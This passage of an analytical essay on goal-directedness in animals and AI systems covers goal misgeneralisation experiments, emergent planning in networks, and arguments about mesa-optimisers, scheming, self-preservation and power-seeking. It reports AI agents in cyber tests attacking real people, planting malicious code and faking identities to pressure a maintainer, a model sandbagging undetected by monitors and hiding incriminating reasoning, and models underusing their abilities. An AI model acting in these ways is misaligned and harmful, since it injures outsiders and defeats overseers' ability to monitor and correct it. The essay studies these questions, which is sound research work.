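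Richens and colleagues suggest their theorem could help explain how abilities such as planning and imagination arose in nature. An animal that had to succeed at many different tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, would have to learn a world model. This is plausible for some animals, but it needs evidence that they succeed at a wide enough range of tasks, and a desert ant's reliable return home is not enough.

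### Models that nobody uses

An agent doesn't necessarily use the model that an investigator can recover from it. The 10,000 reflexes for the grid contain a complete map. An investigator can tell whether two neighbouring squares connect by checking whether the entry for getting from one to the other leads straight across. The investigator could recover all 180 links this way, but only 99 from the table for a single target. An agent that followed the full set of tables would still walk into a new barrier.

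Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the agent's internal workings, as some have done with trained networks.

Neither theorem shows whether an agent has an explicit goal. In the good regulator theorem, the person describing the system decides which outcomes to measure, and nothing in the regulator has to represent the result it produces. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, someone else gives the agent its goal and subgoals, so the agent never has to work out that it needs a key to open a door. That theorem doesn't cover bacteria, because nobody can give a bacterium a list of new goals to pursue.

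Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and *inverse reinforcement learning*. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. Their own method recovers the world model from the policy and the goal, so it works only if the investigator already knows what the agent is trying to do.

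## Artificial agents whose goals nobody wrote down

Investigators usually knew what an early AI agent was trying to do, because a programmer had written the goal into it. Today programmers more often write a training procedure and have to find out afterwards what goals the trained agent pursues.

### Planners and layered robots

Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, pushed boxes around a few specially prepared rooms. A person typed in a goal, such as getting a certain box into a certain room, and a program called STRIPS searched for a series of actions that would achieve it. The goal was fully explicit, since anyone could print it out and read it.

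But planning everything in advance was slow, and the world could change before the robot finished. In the 1980s, some researchers turned to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people form intentions partly so that they don't have to keep rethinking their decisions. A *belief-desire-intention* agent, or BDI agent, keeps separate records of what it believes about the world, what it would like to achieve and what it has committed to doing. Suppose a delivery robot believes there is a parcel in room 3, and wants both to deliver it and to recharge. It commits to the delivery, picks a ready-made plan and follows it without reconsidering at every step. If it learns that someone has taken the parcel, it drops the intention and goes to recharge.

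BDI agents did well at jobs that people could describe beforehand. Michael Georgeff and colleagues applied an early one, the Procedural Reasoning System, to handling faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. An operator could ask such an agent what it was doing and why. In 1991 simulations, David Kinny and Georgeff found that agents that rarely reconsidered their intentions did best in a world that changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast.

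The approach stalled because people had to write so much. Someone had to choose the terms for describing the agent's surroundings, connect those terms to its sensors, and supply a plan for each kind of situation. The agent often had no suitable plan for a situation nobody had foreseen.

Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and from the mid-1980s he and his colleagues at MIT built robots with layered control systems. The lowest layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, the next might make it wander, and a higher one might send it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors and ran all the time. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no central part held the robot's goals.

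One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from the laboratory's offices. A layer that recognised cans drove the robot up to one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself. Collecting cans was therefore an implicit goal, which Herbert's engineers had in mind but nothing in Herbert represented.

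Layered robots reacted quickly and coped with cluttered rooms and passers-by, which many earlier robots that relied on planning could not. But it was hard to give them new tasks. Nobody could simply tell Herbert to fetch a cup instead, and each added layer made the interactions between layers harder to predict. Many later robots combined the two approaches, with a planner on top of fast reactive layers.

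### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward, and training searches for a policy that earns it. Several policies may earn the same reward during training but produce different behavior afterwards.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent stays capable in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its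 training rewarded.

An agent can often reach a target without pursuing it, so its success rate can be a poor guide to its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, because a character that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

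The agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the end wall".

The network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin's presence did not discernibly change these values. An investigator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's values would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

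More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. The agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later cope with coins anywhere in it.

Agents can also learn to pursue a means as if it were an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was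 carrying.

The CoinRun agent's goal of moving right is best classed as implicit. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce the behaviour without any inner state that represents the end of the level, and these experiments didn't test for such a state. Langosco and colleagues do count such behaviour as goal-directed, using the test that compares how well the descriptions "agent" and "device" predict behaviour. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9 per cent of being an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. But because this test uses only behaviour, it can't distinguish an explicit goal from an implicit one.

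### Moving a target inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of a similar agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

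The agent's choice can be partly predicted from distances in the maze. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes diverge, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that compared the lengths of the two routes would have no reason to use a straight-line distance that ignores walls. The cheese seems to attract this agent by looking close, much as a nearby stimulus can trigger a drive in an animal.

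About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked where the cheese was. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the 11 grids with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

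They then left the cheese alone and raised one number out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited number. It was easier to redirect towards squares near its usual route to the top-right corner. It sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Editing all 11 grids worked only slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

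These edits may have changed the agent's goal, or they may only have given it something like a false belief about where the cheese was. A desert ant's home vector could likewise be a goal or a belief about where home is. In either case, an identifiable inner state stands for a place and the agent uses it to choose its moves, so the cheese is an explicit goal in the sense used here. But the edits don't reveal a separate state that makes the agent want cheese.

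It is unclear whether the corner is an explicit goal. Mini and colleagues calculated a pattern of activity that made the agent more likely to go to the corner when they added it to the network. If the network used this pattern to represent the corner as a goal, subtracting it should have made the agent less likely to go there, but it didn't.

### Plans that nobody programmed

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to deliberation in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a character must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The character can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the puzzle impossible to solve.

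Some programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn a model of their environment and use a search procedure to look ahead. The Sokoban network was built without a search procedure. It was also "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate model of the game, though it could develop something similar during training. It updated its internal activity three times before each move, which gave it time to compute.

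Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would store, for each square, the direction from which the character would next enter it, if ever, and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it. They then trained *probes*, small programs meant to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, probably too few to solve the puzzle by itself, yet the probes predicted both directions far better than similar probes given only the board.

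Put together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the character stand still for five steps at the start, the plans became more accurate.

A probe might read out information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route read as planned. They counted an edit as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

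| What the edit was meant to change | Success, depending on the layer edited | Success of random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Changing the agent's plan changed what it did many moves later. This is much better evidence than a good score at the game. It also shows more than the theorem that recovers a world model from an agent's behaviour, which can't show whether the agent uses the model.

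The evidence that the network compares plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. If it does compare plans, it deliberates in Sourbut's sense, although nobody wrote the procedure. Its intermediate goals, such as getting one box to one target by a certain route, are explicit. The probes tested only for routes, so they don't show whether the network also has a state that represents solving the whole puzzle. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in any environment.

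### A language model and a useless key

Language models differ from these game-playing networks because a user can give them a goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text version of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model could write out its reasoning before each move. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

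The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right.

The model still sometimes fetched a key it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs but picked up the key in 17 per cent. Of its wrong moves, 75 per cent took it closer to the key, compared with perhaps half if they had been random.

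In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in identical grids without the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have learned this from text, whereas the agent that hoarded keys had earned rewards for using them.

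The researchers also used probes to look for a map inside the model. Using the model's activity just before it began to reason, a probe correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares. The probe found the rough positions of the model and the goal but did badly on walls. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for either position was off by less than two steps on average.

Some of the model's mistakes might have been sensible moves on an inaccurate map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent on average were right on the decoded grid. This figure is hard to interpret, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so many mistakes would be right on the decoded grid by chance. The real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better, with about 87 per cent of all moves right on the real grid and 83 per cent on the decoded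 one.

After the model reasoned, the map the probes found was less accurate, but its next move was easier to predict. A probe predicted that move correctly 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent before reasoning. Longer plans were much harder to detect. The best probe got the next five moves right in 7 per cent of cases. Guessing each move at random would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, but that is an easy standard to beat because paths often continue in the same direction.

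Editing the model's activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect on its behaviour. Edits changed the model's choices only when the researchers made them in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move.

The instructions stated the goal square explicitly, and the model had access to them at every step. It is unclear whether the network also represented the goal square explicitly, because the researchers could decode its rough position from the network's internal state but couldn't show that the model used that state. The model's tendency to move toward the key, which nobody had asked for, looks like an implicit goal or perhaps just a bias.

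### Ability and effort

A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate these explanations, since it depends only on what the agent does in the task itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a score that allows for ability:

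score = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging nine measurements reduces this to about 0.27 cm.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates are tallest.

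Suppose that towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. One model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16 cm, so it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another measures badly and could average at most 16 cm, which it does, so it scores 1. The second model is more goal-directed in this sense, although it is less able and its towers are no taller.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without doing so. Long inputs didn't explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did worse than it could have.

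The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. The score did not simply follow ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower from instructions, but were no better than other models when they also had to plan it.

The score is accurate only if the small tasks bring out a model's full ability, and it covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues the stated goal weakly or that it also has another goal. The stated goal is explicit in the prompt, but the score doesn't show whether a goal of finishing quickly would be explicit, implicit or absent.

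These models are now well out of date. The researchers also left out models built to reason at length, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

### What models can do without writing

One advantage of written reasoning is that researchers can read it, as Gemini's remark about measuring again shows. But recent models can do a good deal without writing out their steps, so a model that writes nothing may be doing more than reacting.

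A simple test is to ask a language model to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The model has to recall 92 and 76 and add them to get 168. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts like this without written steps. By December 2025, according to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this question right 128 times out of 128.

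In September 2026, the researcher Rohan Subramani tried longer chains on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport was named after the inventor, and Subramani made the city increasingly hard to identify. The models had to answer in one word, and OpenAI's system reported that they had used no reasoning text.

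| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra's success fell with each extra step, as we would expect if it was working through the steps internally. If it had memorised the answers, the wording should have mattered less. Subramani also made up many of the questions, so those are unlikely to have been in its training data. The test was small, with 20 or 50 attempts per question. Both models failed completely at a code-breaking puzzle.

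Researchers also measure this ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for the hardest problems a model gets right half the time. Subramani reports early indications of about 30 minutes for Astra without written reasoning, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Even so, Astra often failed at chains that Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could finish in under two minutes. The human times can also be uncertain. When Redwood Research measured time horizons on maths problems in 2025, it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long people would take.

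Written reasoning still helps. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 45 with its reasoning mode off, against a median of 7 for comparable models. In September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the firm's score of 61 for Astra with reasoning. The 16-point gap is only a rough guide, because the two scores may come from different versions of the index. A model with its reasoning mode off can also write out steps in its answer, so Subramani's one-word questions are the stricter test.

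Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it passes its internal results through the same layers more than once, as a *looped transformer* does. Raschka explains how such networks work, but treats it as a rumour that Astra is one. If the rumour is true, Astra would have something in common with the Sokoban network, which repeatedly updates its activity before it moves.

Answering a chain of questions isn't deliberation in itself, because a model can look up one fact after another without comparing alternatives. But the Sokoban network seems to compare routes without producing text, so a lack of text is poor evidence that a model isn't deliberating.

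A model's text may also leave out important information. In its *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

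### Acting against its own judgement

A model's description of an action may not match what it does. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when some of them acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two exercises (technical report, quoted in Willison, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The institute says that, as far as it knows, no real harm resulted.

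One of the models that did this was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

A model's answer to a question about harm can be a poor predictor of what it will do during a task. Its judgement of harm may have little effect on its actions, or it may be uncertain whether what it has been told about the target is true. People also do things that they would call wrong if asked.

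Models of this kind reason in text while they work, so this isn't a case of a goal without deliberation. The instructions explicitly gave the model the goal of completing the exercise. It is unclear whether the model attacked the maintainer only as a means to that end, or because training had left it with some further goal that nobody wrote down.

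## Whether AI systems need explicit goal hierarchies

Some trained agents pursue ends that nobody gave them and that researchers haven't found represented inside them. Animals did something similar long before anyone trained a neural network, which suggests an argument about AI:

1. Some organisms pursue ends without deliberating.
2. They can do so because natural selection shaped their behaviour.
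3. Training shapes artificial systems in a similar way.
4. Artificial systems can therefore pursue ends without an explicit goal hierarchy.

### From animals to machines

Some organisms, such as bacteria and digger wasps, clearly pursue ends in the broad sense without deliberating. Organisms that don't deliberate may still have explicit goals, as a desert ant arguably does in its home vector. These examples show that an animal's behaviour can serve an end, even through a series of ordered steps, without the animal reasoning about how the steps fit together.

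Learning and engineering can fit behaviour to an end, as natural selection does. Rats learn habits, and engineers arranged the layers of the robot Herbert so that it would collect cans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without trying to, because a person searched through possible designs for one that would. The paper describes most organisms, such as plants, as likewise carrying out rules of thumb that evolution selected beforehand. So the argument requires only that some process compared the options before the agent had to act.

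Training looks like a selection process. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* proposes that we should expect AI systems to have whatever patterns of thinking lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Biologists explain instincts in much the same way.

A difference between training and evolution strengthens the argument. Evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while training directly adjusts each of a network's internal numbers. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify every connection in a brain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck may favour compact, general methods, such as search, rather than long lists of separate responses. Training has no such bottleneck, so a network may have more room for ready-made reactions than an animal's genes do.

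The argument is weaker for language models because, unlike bacteria, they learn from text by people who make plans and discuss their goals. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a system might need something like human judgement to predict what people do, and could then use that judgement to make its own choices. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. A language model can also reason about its own aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood essay, acknowledges that the essay's model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motivations.

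The conclusion is still right as a claim about what is possible. The agent that ran past the coin is better evidence for it than any animal, because it is an artificial system. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy" that wouldn't survive close scrutiny. The analogy can't show how much an AI system could do without a goal hierarchy. That depends on whether the hierarchy is needed to do a job well, to pose a serious risk, or to let people inspect and correct the system.

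### Doing the job

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever its body is in the hallway. Such a machine might reliably tidy a house, but Grace wouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of tidying or to do well in circumstances its reflexes didn't cover.

Reflex tables for a grid have the same weakness. So does a program that plays noughts and crosses from a table, an example from AI researcher Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the program keeps making rows of three, while a program that searches for the best move still plays perfectly.

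Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when it pays for an agent to search for itself. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, each of which halves the number of policies still in the running. Suppose training can supply P bits, and the agent will face N situations that each require completely different behaviour. Training can spend its bits on ready-made responses, which it must divide among the N situations, or on an ability to search, which the agent can use in all of them:

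bits per situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here x is the number of bits of search the agent does in each situation, and f(x) is how hard it is for training to produce that ability. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search adds 50 to f(x).

| Number of situations | Ready-made responses only | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 20 bits |
| 50 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 20 bits |

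In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, with 1,000 situations, ready-made responses only halve the number of candidate policies, while search narrows a million candidates to about one. The model probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because one reaction often works in many situations, as *E. coli*'s rule for tumbling works in any number of gradients.

Long tasks are also hard for a system that only reacts. If it makes the right move 99 per cent of the time and a single wrong move is fatal, it will finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. But length matters much less if the system can recover from its mistakes. A bacterium can swim the wrong way thousands of times, because later runs make up for it. Looking ahead is most useful when a mistake is permanent, as when a Sokoban player pushes a box into a corner.

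In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith considers the need for general ability one of the strongest reasons to expect AI systems to reason explicitly about how to reach their goals. People can often do a decent job of a task they have never tried, just from a description. But reasoning is slow, so a bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who thinks through every trade, even if those instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman systems to rely partly on rules of thumb.

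Training can produce planning without anyone programming it in, as it seems to have done in the Sokoban network. This is a good reply to the objection about new and long tasks, but accepting it means giving up part of the argument from animals, because a network that plans is no longer just reacting. An AI system probably needs no goal hierarchy for narrow or repetitive work. For long, unfamiliar work, it probably has to represent some subgoals and compare ways of reaching them. But nobody has to program those subgoals in, and they needn't all serve one final goal.

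### Does danger require search?

People who worry about AI often imagine a system that searches for the best way to achieve a bad goal. Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. Training is an optimiser in this sense, and if it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser*.

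A mesa-optimiser's goal can misgeneralise, as the CoinRun agent's did. If all the doors in training are red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to search for routes to red things. Such an agent will skilfully find its way to the furniture when the doors are blue and the furniture is red.

This definition is useful for researchers who look inside networks, but it doesn't cover everything that could be dangerous. An agent that headed for red things by reflex would also ignore the blue doors, though it couldn't work out how to reach a red chair in a locked room. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. Shah describes an agent that searches for actions beginning with the letter A, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal.

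The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead divides agency into six capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Capacity | What a system might be like without it |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It has a detailed model of the world that leaves out the system itself |
| Planning | It considers only a few kinds of plan, or none |
| Consequentialism | It follows rules whatever the results |
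| Scale | It ignores effects that are far away or far in the future |
| Coherence | It has conflicting aims, as people often do |
| Flexibility | It sticks to its first plan when circumstances change |

A satellite navigation device, for example, chooses routes by their results, but only their results for the journey itself. Ngo thinks that intelligence alone won't produce these capacities and that training has to favour them. A system with all six and bad aims would be especially dangerous, but one that lacked flexibility could also do a lot of harm if it ran a power station.

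### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness *clean* if one part of the system holds the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so that someone could replace the goal without changing the rest. Goal-directedness is *messy* if the system's behaviour comes from a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in the middle. We can plan a career, but we also eat biscuits we didn't want until we saw them.

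Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is an account of how messy motives form. As *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) summarises it, human values are influences on our decisions that particular contexts activate and rewards strengthen. If you find a friend's smile rewarding, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the juice pouch, to move around to find it, and eventually to model where it might be. Something similar might happen in AI systems, since developers often train them by reinforcement.

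A shard is a little like one of the digger wasp's moods, because the situation helps determine which one is active. But a baby who models where the juice might be has begun to plan, so a system made of shards might deliberate a good deal, and its plans would serve several different motives. The maze agent that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner fits this picture, though it also fits other theories.

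A system with messy motives can still do harm, as people do, but it may be less likely to *scheme*. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith suggests that this may require cleaner goal-directedness than being an honest assistant does. The schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its goals, and it must be ready to stop when that changes.

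Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate the wages and someone who loves the work. The advocate would probably do the job worse, because compassion would interfere. But spies often work well for governments they despise, so conflicting motives don't necessarily prevent scheming.

Grace calls a system a *pseudo-agent* if it pushes towards an outcome without consistently taking every opportunity to bring it about. Every real system is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximising would take too much computation. Pseudo-agents range from an ordinary thermostat to something close to a perfect maximiser, such as a thermostat that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 20 °C.

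*Weak pseudo-agents* maximise even less than people do. A weak pseudo-agent that worked for a supermarket might forecast sales and make strategic plans, but it wouldn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because it wouldn't have learned to behave like that.

Grace thinks there are economic reasons to build weak pseudo-agents. Customers want an AI that can take an objective and work out the details without causing damage. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unexpected ways. But Grace acknowledges that companies may build systems that are more agentic than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

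### Does consistency lead to a goal?

Some people expect advanced AI systems to become more consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple, gaining three pennies.

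*Coherence arguments* use losses like this to show that a rational agent should act as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this doesn't mean a sufficiently advanced AI will relentlessly pursue some goal, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises utility, but it doesn't try to acquire resources or even repair itself so that it can keep twitching.

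Shah is right that consistency alone doesn't make a system dangerous. Coherence arguments don't show that a system will pursue results, but training may lead it to. If developers reward results, training will tend to favour a system that gets them over one that goes round in circles.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also argues that some pressure towards goal-directedness remains. In the later essay, Grace adds that this pressure may not lead anywhere sensible. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it decides that oranges are worth no more than pears, it will be just as inconsistent as before. We don't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how much of it would be dangerous.

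### Self-preservation without reasoning

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some things, such as staying alive and having resources, are useful for almost any goal. For example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. An agent can pursue these things without working out why they are useful. A frog that jumps into a pond protects itself, and a wasp that stocks her nest gathers resources, though neither needs to know what the behaviour is for. Natural selection favoured these behaviours because of their results.

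Sourbut argues that if a deliberating system can't achieve its goal in one round of deliberation, it will usually do better if its actions lead to further, better-equipped deliberation with the same aim. It could do this by surviving, copying itself or delegating the task. Sourbut treats whether a system will discover this as a separate question. A system shaped by selection might not need to discover it, because selection could have built in the behaviour.

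AI training is less likely than evolution to build in self-preservation. Every living organism descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, but a network in training doesn't usually have to keep itself running. It may learn to avoid dying in a game, but learning to dodge ghosts in Pac-Man teaches it nothing about a person who might close the program. Reflexes protect an agent from the kinds of threat that came up while they were forming, but an agent that can reason about means and ends could recognise a new threat.

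Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that any generally intelligent agent will need animal-like drives, including self-preservation, to succeed in a complex and dangerous world. This seems too strong for artificial agents, since people can maintain them and restart them when they fail.

Agents can also tend to stay alive without being good at maximising anything. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost will kill him, or right, where he can get a cherry or an apple. If we assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order, going right is best in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

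Turner and Tadepalli proved that the same tendency to seek power appears in many other ways of making decisions, provided they are *retargetable*. Roughly, this means that every setting that makes Pac-Man choose death can be rearranged into one that makes him choose something else. Even choosing an outcome at random counts as retargetable, which suggests that "seeking power" has a very weak meaning here.

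Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to the training process rather than to the finished agent. A frog that always jumps the same way isn't retargetable, but developers can train similar networks to do many different things. Training could therefore produce agents that tend to keep their options open without reasoning about why. Their theorem is about most possible settings, though, and developers don't choose settings at random, so it may not hold for the ones they choose.

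### Would a system pursue power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too. To cause the catastrophe people worry about, an AI would have to pursue power so far that it permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this is likely.

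Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered that it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answers about harm can fail to predict its behaviour, as they did with Claude Mythos 5.

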